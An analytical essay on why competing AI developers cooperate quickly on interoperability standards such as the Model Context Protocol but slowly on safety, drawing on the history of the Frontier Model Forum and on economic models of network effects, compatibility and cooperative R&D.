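# Cooperation between rival AI firms on interoperability standards and on safety

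## What is being compared, and where it stood before late 2024

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI models also cooperate on technical standards and on safety. Technical standards let the products of different makers connect. On safety, the companies exchange findings about dangers in their models and make promises about how to handle them. Both kinds of cooperation made news in one week of March 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) reports that on 26 March OpenAI announced support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data that its rival Anthropic had released in November 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates*, the industry-funded safety body announced on 28 March that all its member companies had signed an agreement on warning one another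 about certain dangers.

OpenAI took four months to adopt a competitor's protocol. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had a mandate to set up information-sharing from July 2023, but its members took twenty months to sign an agreement. The FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and narrow in scope. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in both efforts. Why do such firms cooperate so much more readily on interoperability than on safety?

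A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The boundary is not precise. When Anthropic (2023) and three other companies founded the FMF, they defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition excludes every model already on sale. A year later, companies that made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul used a more workable definition that covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced.

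A protocol is a set of rules for how two programs exchange messages, including how they format requests and answers and how they handle errors. It becomes an interoperability standard when a firm publishes it so that different makers' products can work together. SiliconANGLE gives the example of a retailer that connects a language model to its database of product listings to generate shopping advice. With MCP, the retailer puts a small program called a server in front of the database. The server lists what it can do in the protocol's format, so any AI application that follows the protocol can read the list, send a request and get data back.

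The model is worth more to the retailer with that connection than without it. Economists call goods that make each other more valuable, such as printers and ink, complements. Complementarity may explain why rivals cooperate readily on standards but hesitantly on safety. A shared standard brings every AI company more tools for its product, whoever wrote the standard, while most safety research brings no such benefit. There are alternatives to this complementarity explanation. Safety findings may be too confidential to share. A firm cannot observe how hard its rivals work at safety and may suspect them of relying on its work instead of doing their own. Company lawyers may also worry about antitrust law, which forbids some agreements between competitors.

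Safety research is work to find out whether a model can cause serious harm and to prevent that harm. The FMF's founders named several branches of it in 2023. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. Scalable oversight deals with supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. The founders also planned a public library of evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, including what it can do for someone with bad intentions. Some of this work helps to sell a model, since business customers would rather not buy one that a stranger can hijack with a carefully worded email. The complementarity explanation can therefore be a claim only about most safety research, and its strength depends largely on how large that share is.

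### Measuring cooperation

A technical standard and a safety agreement are different sorts of object, so "faster" and "deeper" need pinning down. Five measures apply to both.

The first measure is the time from when someone publicly proposes an arrangement to when a rival uses it, which can be well after the rival signs or praises it. The second is the number of firms that join, with the most weight on the proposer's competitors, because a hundred small suppliers joining a scheme would be little evidence of whether rivals can cooperate. The third is what each firm has to give up or reveal. A company that supports a protocol gives up some engineering time and a little control over its own product, while one that reports a flaw in its model shows a competitor its weak spots and perhaps its methods.

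The other two concern how firmly an arrangement holds: whether outsiders can see if a firm complies, and whether a firm can withdraw and what happens if it does. Anyone can check whether a product supports a protocol by trying to connect to it, since the connection fails immediately if it doesn't. Outsiders can't easily tell when a company has found a danger and kept quiet. A developer that drops a popular protocol cuts its customers off from the tools that depend on it, while one that drops a voluntary safety promise risks some bad press.

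These measures somewhat favour standards, because compliance with a protocol is inherently visible and safety work is not. Weak results on safety are therefore weaker evidence of reluctance than they seem.

Safety activities also differ widely in what they demand of a firm. Exchanging findings demands the least. For example, one company might tell the others that it has discovered a way around a model's safeguards and explain how it closed the gap. Testing each other's models demands more, since a company has to let a competitor probe its product and perhaps publish the results. Agreeing on common rules constrains a firm's future conduct, at least on paper. Limiting development demands the most, because a company holds back a model or slows its work on more capable ones. When developers do this by mutual agreement, they have a pacing agreement. It would be unfair to conclude that safety cooperation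 is weak by comparing the adoption of MCP with a pacing agreement, as no industry gives up its main product lightly. Exchanging findings and agreeing on common rules are closer comparisons.

### Safety bodies and promises, 2016 to 2024

AI companies met over safety and ethics years before they met over standards for AI agents. On 28 September 2016 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, announced a non-profit with Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016). He described a forum for open discussion that would also develop best practices on ethical questions. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* listed the partnership's research topics at the time as ethics and inclusivity, privacy, technology reliability and interoperability, so the companies evidently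 planned to address ethics and interoperability in the same body.

Members gave the Partnership fees and their employees' time, and could leave whenever they liked. The Chinese search company Baidu joined in 2018 and later withdrew. *Baidu leaves Partnership on AI* reports that the company blamed the high membership fees and its own finances. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 after about a year, writing to the leadership that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Access Now held firm positions, including support for an outright ban on facial recognition, and was bound to find a consensus forum frustrating. Still, its complaint was about members' conduct, which a safety body has to change if it is to achieve more than holding meetings.

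In 2018, OpenAI made a much more demanding promise on its own. Its Charter deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

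On paper, this is the strongest safety cooperation that any frontier developer offered before 2024, since OpenAI would have stopped competing. But OpenAI alone would decide whether the conditions were met, by judging whether the other project shared its values and estimating that project's odds of success. No rival made a matching promise, and no outsider could have established that OpenAI had broken this one. OpenAI still treated the clause as meaningful. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the features of the company's structure that were meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

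The clause's current status is unclear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, issued new principles in April 2026, and they do not mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Yet the Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That statement has no trigger and no duty to stop competing, but it does raise the possibility of pausing together with others.

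In a lesser-known passage of its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important as that happened. A leading developer thus forecast that rivals would keep exchanging safety work even as they disclosed less about everything else.

They might have done so through the FMF, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched on 26 July 2023. Its tasks for the first year were to identify best practices, advance safety research, and set up trusted, secure ways for companies and governments to share information. Not everyone accepted this stated purpose. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be the first true AI lobby*, described a trade organisation that wanted to help craft regulation. The founders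 had listed collaboration with policymakers among their objectives. But a body can both lobby and do safety work, so what its members contribute is a better test of its stated purpose.

OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) reported that in October 2023 the four companies and several philanthropic donors committed over $10 million to an AI Safety Fund, to pay independent researchers for new ways of testing models. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the fund at $12 million and its first round at $4 million, spread over 12 recipients. The fund helped produce the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can give practical help with experiments on viruses. Any developer can use such a test, and none had to reveal anything to get it, because the money went to outsiders. The FMF's own operating revenue was $2 million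 in the 2024 financial year. That is enough to run a secretariat and some working groups, but it is a tiny sum for companies of this size and would not pay for much research.

Members of the FMF were slower to share knowledge. The October 2023 announcement included a shared definition of red teaming (the structured probing of an AI system for harmful capabilities and outputs) and some case studies. It also said a process was being developed for laboratories to tell each other about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The companies added that some members had already discovered capabilities relevant to national security. Even so, seventeen months passed before the members signed the March 2025 agreement. In the meantime the FMF published briefs, including two in July 2024, one on basic security practices and one on early best practices for safety evaluations.

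Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, bringing the FMF to six firms. It still had the same six in June 2026, when its executive director, Meserole (2026), named them in testimony to a congressional subcommittee. When it welcomed Amazon and Meta, the FMF gave a reason for cooperating on safety that sounds like the complementarity explanation in reverse: the safer frontier AI is, the more useful and beneficial it will be to society. That may be true, but the complementarity explanation depends on the difference between a benefit to society and a benefit to the company that pays for the work.

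The day after Amazon and Meta joined, the British and South Korean governments announced a wider set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations agreed to them, including all six FMF members, xAI, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers both common rules and limits on development. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not stay below them, it would commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

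The Frontier AI Safety Commitments involved more firms than anything the AI industry had achieved on interfaces by that date, and they were agreed quickly. But each company sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and decides for itself whether it has crossed them. Signatories promised to tell the public what they have done, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They may change their approach later if they publish their reasons. On the exchange of findings, they promised only "to work toward information sharing". No company's commitment depends on its rivals keeping theirs, so a firm that holds back a model has no assurance that the others will do the same. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI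 Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That growth is easier to understand given how much the commitments leave to each signatory's judgement.

The Seoul signatories also committed to internal and external red teaming, but they could choose the external testers, so a company could meet the commitment without giving a competitor access to its models. The public record before November 2024 shows no case of two frontier developers testing each other's models by agreement.

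### Interfaces, 2017 to 2024

No counterpart to the FMF existed for interfaces in these years. The closest was the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX), a file format for trained models that Facebook and Microsoft announced in September 2017, a year after the Partnership on AI. A network trained with one company's software often would not run in another's, so ONNX provided a common way to record the network's operations and the numbers it had learned. Amazon and several chip makers soon backed it, and in 2019 it moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google, whose TensorFlow was then the most widely used framework for training networks, did not join.

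ONNX is useful to people who exchange model files, but it does little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep the files of their leading models secret and sell access over the internet. Such firms could still share a way for outside software to reach a model, or for a model to reach outside software, without releasing the files.

OpenAI tried the second of these in March 2023 with ChatGPT plugins. The owner of a web service, such as a travel site, wrote a short description of what the service could do and which requests it accepted. ChatGPT read the description and called the service when a conversation required it. Two months later Microsoft said it would use the same format in its own assistants, but Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and so a poor example of a rival. Google built its own extensions, and OpenAI shut plugins down in the spring of 2024.

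A plugin made ChatGPT more useful in much the way that an MCP server makes an AI application more useful, and the format was available for others to copy, but independent frontier developers did not adopt it. If complements were enough to bring rivals together, plugins should have spread, so the complementarity explanation is incomplete. Something else must distinguish the two cases, perhaps the terms on which OpenAI offered the format, the number of tools already using it, or how reliably the models of 2023 could use tools.

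Below the level of consumer products, the companies' formats diverged. In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, which lets a programmer describe a function, such as one that looks up the weather, to a model. The model replies with the function's name and the values to put into it, and the programmer's software runs the function and returns the result to the model. Google and Anthropic released equivalents over the following year that worked the same way but differed in their details. OpenAI expected the description of a function's inputs under the label "parameters", Anthropic under "input_schema", and the two also differed in how a program passed the result back. Translating between the formats was tedious rather than hard, but anyone who built a tool for several companies' models had to write and maintain a translation for each.

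Companies came to use a common format for requests to the models themselves, without ever agreeing to do so. The format came from OpenAI's application programming interface (API), the set of commands that other software uses to send text to OpenAI's models and receive answers. Makers of free software for running models copied it during 2023. Mistral AI adopted the chat format for its own service that December, and in November 2024 both xAI and Google let programmers reach their models with software written for OpenAI's. Copying the format helps a challenger because customers can try its model by changing only the internet address, access key and model name in their existing programs. OpenAI had shared only its public documentation. It had not promised to keep the format stable and could change it at any time without consulting the companies that had copied it.

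## Why rivals agree on compatible products: the economics, 1985 to 2002

Independent rivals copied OpenAI's request format but not its plugin format. Economists began to model choices like these in the 1980s, when makers of computers, video games and data networks had to decide whether their products would work with a competitor's. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) asked which firms would want compatibility and which would resist it.

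### Network effects

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each owner as more people own it or something compatible with it. A telephone, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. Katz and Shapiro also describe an indirect network effect. Software companies write more programs for a computer that has sold well, so each buyer benefits from the other buyers without contacting them. Tools for AI applications have this indirect effect, because the maker of a calendar or a database would rather write a connection for an application with many users than for one with few.

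Compatibility determines how far the network reaches. If two makes of computer run the same software, a software company deciding what to write counts the customers of both makes rather than those of only one.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, each buyer is willing to pay a basic amount, which differs from buyer to buyer, plus an extra amount that depends on how many customers the buyer expects the network to have. Buyers form their expectations, firms decide how much to sell, and prices settle at the level that sells it all. Katz and Shapiro consider only outcomes in which the expectations come true. When products are incompatible, the same products and costs can lead to several such outcomes. The firms may divide the market equally, or one firm may take all of it simply because buyers expected it to. When all products are compatible, there is only one such outcome, in which firms with equal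 costs have equal shares and the industry sells more than it would under partial or no compatibility.

More surprisingly, Katz and Shapiro show that a monopolist's profit can rise when a competitor enters the market. Buyers expect a monopolist to charge high prices and so attract fewer customers, and they pay less for a product when they expect its network to be small. The monopolist could promise larger sales, but buyers have no reason to believe it while it is the only seller. A competitor's entry makes the larger network believable. The owner of a technology may therefore have reason to open it to rivals even if it could have kept them out.

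Usually, though, the firms disagree. Those with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while those with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it. Who prevails depends on how the products become compatible. Any firm can refuse to take part in a joint standard, but a single firm can build an adapter without the others' consent. In the 1960s, for example, the computer maker Honeywell wrote a program that let its machines run software written for IBM's, and it did not need IBM's agreement. The companies that copied OpenAI's request format did much the same.

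### When the owner of a technology should share it

A small example gives the size of the incentives. Two firms sell similar products, and each decides how much to sell. The price that firm *i* gets is a_i minus the total that both firms sell, where a_i is what its keenest buyer would pay. Call the difference between a_i and the cost of making one unit the firm's maximum margin, m_i. If the firms sell q_1 and q_2, firm 1's profit is

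q_1 × (m_1 − q_1 − q_2).

Firm 1 does best when it sells (m_1 − q_2)/2, and firm 2 when it sells (m_2 − q_1)/2. Solving the two equations together gives

q_1 = (2m_1 − m_2)/3.

At that point the margin firm 1 earns on each unit also equals q_1, so its profit is q_1 squared. Katz and Shapiro derive the same formula for any number of firms. In their model the benefit of compatibility depends on the number of customers that buyers expect, whereas the example fixes it.

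If both maximum margins are 60, each firm sells 20 units and earns 400. Suppose firm 1 then develops a technology, such as a way to connect its product to outside tools. If both firms use it, toolmakers write many tools for it and both maximum margins rise to 66. If firm 1 keeps it to itself, toolmakers have fewer customers and firm 1's gain is probably smaller. The table shows two possibilities for that gain.

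| | Maximum margin, owner and rival | Owner earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 60 and 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Both use it | 66 and 66 | 484 | 484 |
| Owner keeps it and gains 1 | 61 and 60 | about 427 | about 387 |
| Owner keeps it and gains 5 | 65 and 60 | about 544 | about 336 |

An owner that would gain only 1 alone should share, because it earns 484 by sharing and 427 by going alone. An owner that would gain 5 alone should keep the advantage to itself. If sharing gives each firm a gain of s and going alone gives the owner a gain of g, the owner sells (60 + s)/3 when it shares and (60 + 2g)/3 when it goes alone. It should therefore share when s is greater than 2g, that is, when its gain from going alone is less than half the shared gain. The private gain counts double because it also makes the rival cut back its sales, whereas a shared gain makes the rival expand.

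The decision to share depends on the gap between s and g. If a technology is worth just as much to its owner whether or not the rival has it, then s equals g, the condition fails, and the owner keeps the technology. An owner shares because a network effect makes the technology more valuable when the rival has it too.

The rule becomes stricter with more competitors. By the same algebra, with *n* equal firms, the owner should share the technology with all of them only if its gain alone is less than 1/*n* of the shared gain. With five firms the limit is a fifth, so an owner that can gain 1 alone still narrowly prefers to share a gain of 6. But the shared gain should grow as more firms adopt the technology and more toolmakers follow.

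Adopting a shared standard also costs money, because a firm has to rewrite its software. Each firm in the two-firm example gains 84 from the standard, so it will refuse if the rewrite costs more than that.

### Leaders, and payments between firms

The same rule shows why a leader may resist. Suppose firm 1 already has a large network, so its maximum margin is 66 while firm 2's is 60. Firm 1 earns 576 and firm 2 earns 324. Compatibility would give both firms the combined network and raise both maximum margins to 68, so each would earn about 514. Firm 2 would gain 190, and firm 1 would lose 62 even though its product had improved. Firm 1 would come out ahead only if compatibility raised both maximum margins above 72. Firm 2's would then have risen by more than 12, which is twice firm 1's original lead of 6.

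Total profit still rises in this case, from 900 to about 1,028, so firm 2 could pay firm 1 a fee of 100 and leave both better off. Katz and Shapiro conclude that such payments make an industry standard more likely. They also conclude that any industry-wide standard that raises the firms' combined profit is good for society, as long as the costs of compatibility don't grow with output. But they warn that a fee charged on each unit sold can lead the firms to sell less, as a cartel would.

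A payment would also make sharing worthwhile for both firms in the table's failed case. The owner that gained 5 alone gives up about 60 by sharing, while its rival gains about 148, so any lump sum between those figures would leave both better off. Stephen Margolis and a co-author argue more generally, against this literature, that ownership and contracts can resolve many of the problems economists had described as network externalities. That is a fair objection where a firm can charge for licensing its technology. It has less force for an open standard that anyone may use free of charge, because the owner has given up the fee and must gain from the sharing itself.

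### If every buyer already buys

In the example above, the shared standard raised total sales from 40 units to 44 because the better product drew in people who had not been buying. Katz and Shapiro guarantee this by assuming that there are always more potential customers who have not yet bought, however far the price falls or the product improves. They say they made this assumption to avoid dealing with a market in which everyone buys.

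A model that goes back to the economist Harold Hotelling in 1929 covers the market they left out. In it, 40 buyers are spread evenly along a line that represents taste, with one firm at each end. A buyer next to firm 1 finds its product ideal, and one at the far end loses 20 in value by using it. Each buyer purchases one unit from one of the two firms. If p_1 and p_2 are the firms' prices above cost, firm 1 has 20 + p_2 − p_1 customers, because buyers in the middle switch to the cheaper firm. Each firm does best by charging 20 above cost, and each earns 400, as before.

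Now both firms adopt a standard that makes each product worth 6 more. Because both products improve equally, no buyer has a new reason to switch, and firm 1 still has 20 + p_2 − p_1 customers. Prices don't change, each firm still earns 400, and buyers get the whole benefit. If firm 1 had kept the technology to itself, and it had made its product worth only 1 more, firm 1 would have earned about 413. In a market of this kind, a firm profits more from any private advantage, however small, than from a shared improvement of any size.

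So both firms profit from a standard only if it brings in new customers, leads existing ones to buy more, or reduces the firms' fixed costs. If it only makes both firms' products more valuable, competition passes the benefit on to customers. The same happens when the cost of serving each customer falls equally for both firms, because competition lowers prices. But a firm keeps what it saves on fixed costs, such as the salaries of engineers who would otherwise write and maintain a separate connection for every outside tool.

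How much AI firms gain from compatibility depends a good deal on whether their market can still grow. When people are first trying chatbots and companies are working out what to automate, better connections can create customers, and a business that connects a model to its database may send it far more requests. In a mature market for office subscriptions, where every company has already picked a supplier and pays a flat fee per employee, the same improvement would mostly benefit the customers.

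### Components that buyers can combine

Rivals can also gain from compatibility in a market that isn't growing, if each of them sells all the parts of a system. *Mix and Match* (Matutes and Regibeau, 1988) analysed two firms that each make every component, as a company might sell both computers and printers. The firms first choose whether their components will work with the other firm's, and then they set prices. They chose full compatibility even though the model assumed no network effects. Economides (1989), in *Desirability of Compatibility in the Absence of Network Externalities*, likewise found that prices and profits are higher when components are compatible.

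Firms gain less from cutting prices when their products are compatible, because a cut wins the sale of one component rather than a whole system. Suppose each of the 40 buyers needs a computer and a printer, has separate tastes for each, and loses up to 20 on either if it suits them poorly. Each firm has half the customers. If it lowers the price of its system by 1, it loses 20 on its existing sales and gains one buyer, so it stops cutting when the extra sale earns it 20. If the parts are incompatible, the extra sale is a whole system, so a system sells for 20 above cost. If they are compatible, a cut in the printer's price wins only a printer sale, so the printer alone sells for 20 above cost, and so does the computer. Each firm's profit doubles from 400 to 800 with no new customers.

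Buyers get products closer to their tastes but pay more for them. Matutes and Regibeau found that some buyers gain, others lose, and buyers as a group may be worse off. An agreement between rivals on an interface therefore doesn't prove that their customers benefit. These models also leave out much of what makes real agreement difficult. In *The Economics of Networks*, his overview of the field, Economides describes a basic case that assumes, among other things, that coordination is costless and that no standard gives one firm a cost advantage.

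The mix-and-match argument probably explains only a little about connections between AI models and tools. It applies only when rivals sell the components on both sides of the interface. Outside firms supply most of the databases, calendars and programming tools that a business wants to connect, so an AI developer has few tool sales of its own that could benefit from higher prices.

### Fighting over a standard, or agreeing on one

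Firms that would all gain from a common format may still fight over whose format it will be. *Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) contrasts a battle to establish a standard with ordinary competition between products that share one. The two forms reduce the industry's profit by different amounts. Sometimes all firms prefer the same form, but when they disagree, either side may prevail.

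On the earlier numbers, a fight can be tempting. Suppose the products stay incompatible and all buyers eventually settle on one. The winner has a maximum margin of 66 and no competitor, so it sells 33 units and earns 1,089. The loser earns nothing. At even odds each firm can expect about 545, which is more than the 484 it would earn under a shared standard. But fighting costs money, in low introductory prices and payments to toolmakers. If each side must spend 100, a firm with even odds should share. A firm that puts its chances at 60 per cent expects about 553 after its expenses and should fight, and two rivals can both believe they have the better chance.

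In 1985, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner explained how an industry can remain with an inferior standard even when no firm wants a fight. Each firm would switch if it were sure the others would follow, but none is sure enough to move first. In *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988), Farrell and Saloner compared two ways to solve this problem. In a committee, firms negotiate before anyone makes an irreversible choice. In the market, one firm commits publicly and hopes the rest will follow. The committee is slower but more likely to end in agreement, and in their model it does better overall despite the delay. The market route can fail because two firms commit to different formats at the same time.

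A mixture, in which firms negotiate but any of them may go ahead without the others, worked even better. Farrell and Saloner found that such moves improve the committee's results. A firm that can act alone is harder to stall, so the others gain less by holding out.

Standards committees risk delay. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) treat negotiation by consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side keeps pressing its own proposal until one gives up. The more a firm stands to earn from its own format, the longer it holds out. A neutral participant who can break deadlocks may help, even without knowing which proposal is best. By this reasoning, a standard should move fastest when its owner earns nothing directly from it and has already released a working version, because other firms then have little to bargain over and are mainly deciding whether to adopt it.

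### Making complements cheap

None of these models explains why a company would pay to create something and then give it away. The programmer Joel Spolsky offered an explanation in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that became popular in the software industry. He wrote that "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements," meaning the things customers buy alongside those products. Demand for a product rises when its complements become cheaper, as when cheap flights to Miami fill hotel rooms there. A company therefore wants many suppliers offering much the same complement at the lowest price they can sustain.

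His main case is the personal computer. IBM built its PC from standard parts and published a manual explaining how they connected. Other companies could then make memory cards, hard drives and printers for it, and as these became cheaper, more people wanted a PC. Microsoft, which supplied the operating system, had kept the right to license it to other companies, and hundreds of manufacturers used IBM's documentation to copy the PC legally. Competition among them lowered the price of computers, which increased demand for Microsoft's operating system just as cheaper add-ins had increased demand for IBM's PC.

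IBM's experience shows the risk of publishing an interface. The manual brought IBM cheap accessories, but it also helped competitors make replacements for IBM's own machine. Whether an open interface helps its owner depends on which of the connected products the owner makes its money from. Spolsky thought that Sun, which sold computers, had misjudged this when it promoted Java, a system for writing programs that run on any make of machine. Java made it easier for Sun's customers to buy their hardware elsewhere.

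The essay is weak evidence. Spolsky picked his cases after seeing how they turned out, and he admits that Netscape, which gave away its web browser to sell server software, may not have had this strategy in mind. Sun acted against its own interests as the theory defines them, as companies sometimes do. But the essay adds to the formal models a reason for a firm to act before any rival has agreed to cooperate. An AI developer that gives toolmakers a free and simple way to connect can expect more and cheaper tools even if no competitor has done the same.

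### Predictions for AI firms

These arguments predict that frontier developers will quickly agree on how to connect their models to tools that other companies make. Developers gain a lot from sharing a format and little from keeping one private, because toolmakers write for the format with the most users and few will bother with one that serves a single application. Sharing also expands the market, since customers who connect more tools use the model more, and each developer spends less on connections of its own. The agreement would probably begin with one firm releasing a format, and a committee would take over later. ChatGPT plugins fit this prediction poorly, because they failed even though rivals were free to copy them. The models can explain that failure only if plugins were worth less to users than they cost a competitor to support. This is plausible, given that OpenAI itself gave plugins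 up, but it is an explanation after the fact.

Agreement should be much harder to reach on an interface that earns money itself, such as a shop inside a chatbot that takes a commission on each sale, or one that keeps customers from leaving, such as a store of everything an assistant remembers about its user. The owner can get most of the available gain by going alone, and a common format would let customers take their business elsewhere. Firms could still choose to be partly compatible. *Strategic product compatibility in network industries* (Buccella, Fanti and Gori, 2023) treats compatibility as a matter of degree that each firm chooses. A company might well support a standard for importing data into its product but none for exporting it.

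Leaders should resist compatibility more than followers do, as Google did when it led in software for training networks and stayed out of the ONNX file format. But this prediction holds only if compatibility would remove the lead. Suppose customers prefer firm 1 because its model is better, so its maximum margin is 70 and firm 2's is 60, and a shared tool standard adds 6 to each. Firm 1's profit rises from about 711 to about 822, a larger increase than firm 2's. A leading developer should therefore accept a rival's way of connecting tools if customers choose the developer for its model, and resist if they stay mainly for tools that work nowhere else.

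## Why rivals share or withhold research and safety work: the economics, 1986 to 2019

A tool format is worth more to its owner once rivals use it too, but this is seldom true of research results, which are expensive to produce and usually make a rival that learns them a stronger competitor. Companies in many industries still do research together, and in the 1980s American and European authorities began to permit more of it. Economists then asked whether rivals would do more research together than apart, and which kinds of research they would do more of.

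### Sharing costs and sharing results

A spillover is the share of the benefit from one firm's research that reaches its rivals without payment, for instance when an engineer changes jobs or a competitor takes a product apart. *Strategic R&D Cooperatives* (Hinloopen, 1998) credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with identifying the dilemma spillovers create. Society gains when knowledge spreads, because other firms needn't pay to rediscover it, but a firm that expects its results to spread has less reason to do the research.

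A year after his compatibility paper with Shapiro, Katz studied firms that agree to share the costs and results of a research project before they start it, in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (Katz, 1986). According to *Katz (1986)* (2016), a set of study notes on the paper, firms first decide whether to join, then agree on rules for sharing costs and results, choose how much research to do, and finally compete for customers. Sharing costs leads a firm to do more research because its partners pay part of the bill, but sharing results leads it to do less because its research strengthens its competitors.

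Firms that share results without sharing costs may innovate less. Katz showed this for royalty-free cross-licensing, in which each firm may use the others' inventions without paying. Research becomes more efficient because several firms use each result, but innovation still falls.

In Katz's model, an industry-wide research agreement tends to benefit society when its members compete only weakly for customers, when their results would reach rivals anyway, when they can share most of what they learn, and when the project is basic research rather than product development. Weak competition helps because the firms then keep more of the savings when shared research lowers their costs. Frontier developers only partly fit this description. Much safety research is basic, and a good deal of it reaches rivals through publication, but the companies compete hard for the same customers.

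### When rivals would do more research together

Hinloopen notes that most later work builds on the model in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Two firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell. If a firm puts in effort *x*, its own cost per unit falls by *x* and its rival's falls by β*x*, where β is the spillover, between 0 and 1. The effort costs γ*x*²/2, so each extra unit of research costs more than the last. The price falls by *b* for every additional unit either firm sells. The maximum margin before any research is *m*.

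If each firm chooses its effort to maximise its own profit, both choose

x = m(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose their efforts together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for sales, both choose

x = m(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

The table applies the formulas to three spillovers in the market from the earlier examples, where *m* is 60, *b* is 1 and each firm earns 400 before any research. Here γ is 2. A spillover of 1 means that the firms give each other all their results.

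| Spillover | Firms choose effort | Effort per firm | Fall in unit cost | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | separately | 15.8 | 18.9 | 443 |
| 0.2 | jointly | 9.5 | 11.4 | 476 |
| 0.8 | separately | 10.5 | 18.9 | 582 |
| 0.8 | jointly | 18.75 | 33.75 | 625 |
| 1 | separately | 8.6 | 17.1 | 588 |
| 1 | jointly | 24 | 48 | 720 |

The two formulas give the same research effort when the spillover is one half. Joint decisions reduce research below that level and increase it above.

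The threshold comes from the earlier formula, in which a firm's sales equal twice its own margin minus its rival's, divided by 3 (with *b* at 1). When the rival does one unit of research, the firm's margin rises by β and the rival's by 1, so the firm's sales change by (2β − 1)/3. That unit of research lowers the firm's sales by a fifth of a unit at a spillover of 0.2 and raises them by the same amount at 0.8. Firms that decide together take these effects on each other into account, so they do less research when it hurts the partner and more when it helps.

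A firm can gain by breaking either kind of agreement. At a spillover of 0.2, a firm that secretly raised its effort from 9.5 to 17 would earn about 512, while its partner's earnings would drop to about 408. Amir, Garcia and colleagues, in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels*, call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. They point out that consumers and society benefit when the firms fail to hold back. At a spillover of 0.8, firms are tempted to do too little. A firm that cut its effort from 18.75 to 11.3 would earn about 670, while its partner would earn about 534, less than it would have earned with no agreement.

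When spillovers are low, meaning that research is hard to copy, companies would earn more by slowing it down together even if it posed no danger, and their customers would be worse off. This is awkward for anyone who proposes a pacing agreement, because an outsider who sees only the agreement can't tell whether the companies feared an accident or wanted higher profits.

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms coordinate their research efforts but share no more results than before. Firms can also agree to share results while still choosing their efforts separately. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that such firms achieve less technological progress and charge higher prices than firms that do research on their own. In most of the cases they examined, consumers and producers combined did best when firms shared results and chose their efforts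 jointly.

The bottom rows of the table show a similar pattern. With full sharing and separate decisions, each firm relies on the other's work and cuts its effort to 8.6. Unit costs then fall by 17.1, less than the 18.9 they would fall with a spillover of 0.2. The firms still prefer full sharing because each earns 588 rather than 443. Exchanging results can therefore benefit every participant while slowing the research. Splitting research costs equally would solve this problem. Each firm would choose an effort of 24 without any joint decision, because it would pay half the cost of every unit of research and receive half the benefit.

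The Frontier Model Forum has used both designs, in its AI Safety Fund and its information-sharing agreement. Under these models, a common fund should increase research, while sharing information alone could reduce it. However, the models apply only if firms have a commercial motive to do the research.

Hinloopen reports that many studies confirmed the basic pattern of more joint research at high spillovers and less at low ones, but in his more general version the comparison also depends on how different the products are and how many firms compete. In an erratum to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) added that generic research is harder to keep private than applied development, so it spills over more. This seems to favour cooperation on safety research, much of which is generic.

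### Safety research that earns nothing

In this model, research only lowers the cost of making a unit. Research that raised what customers would pay by the same amount would have the same effect, because the formulas depend only on the margin between the two.

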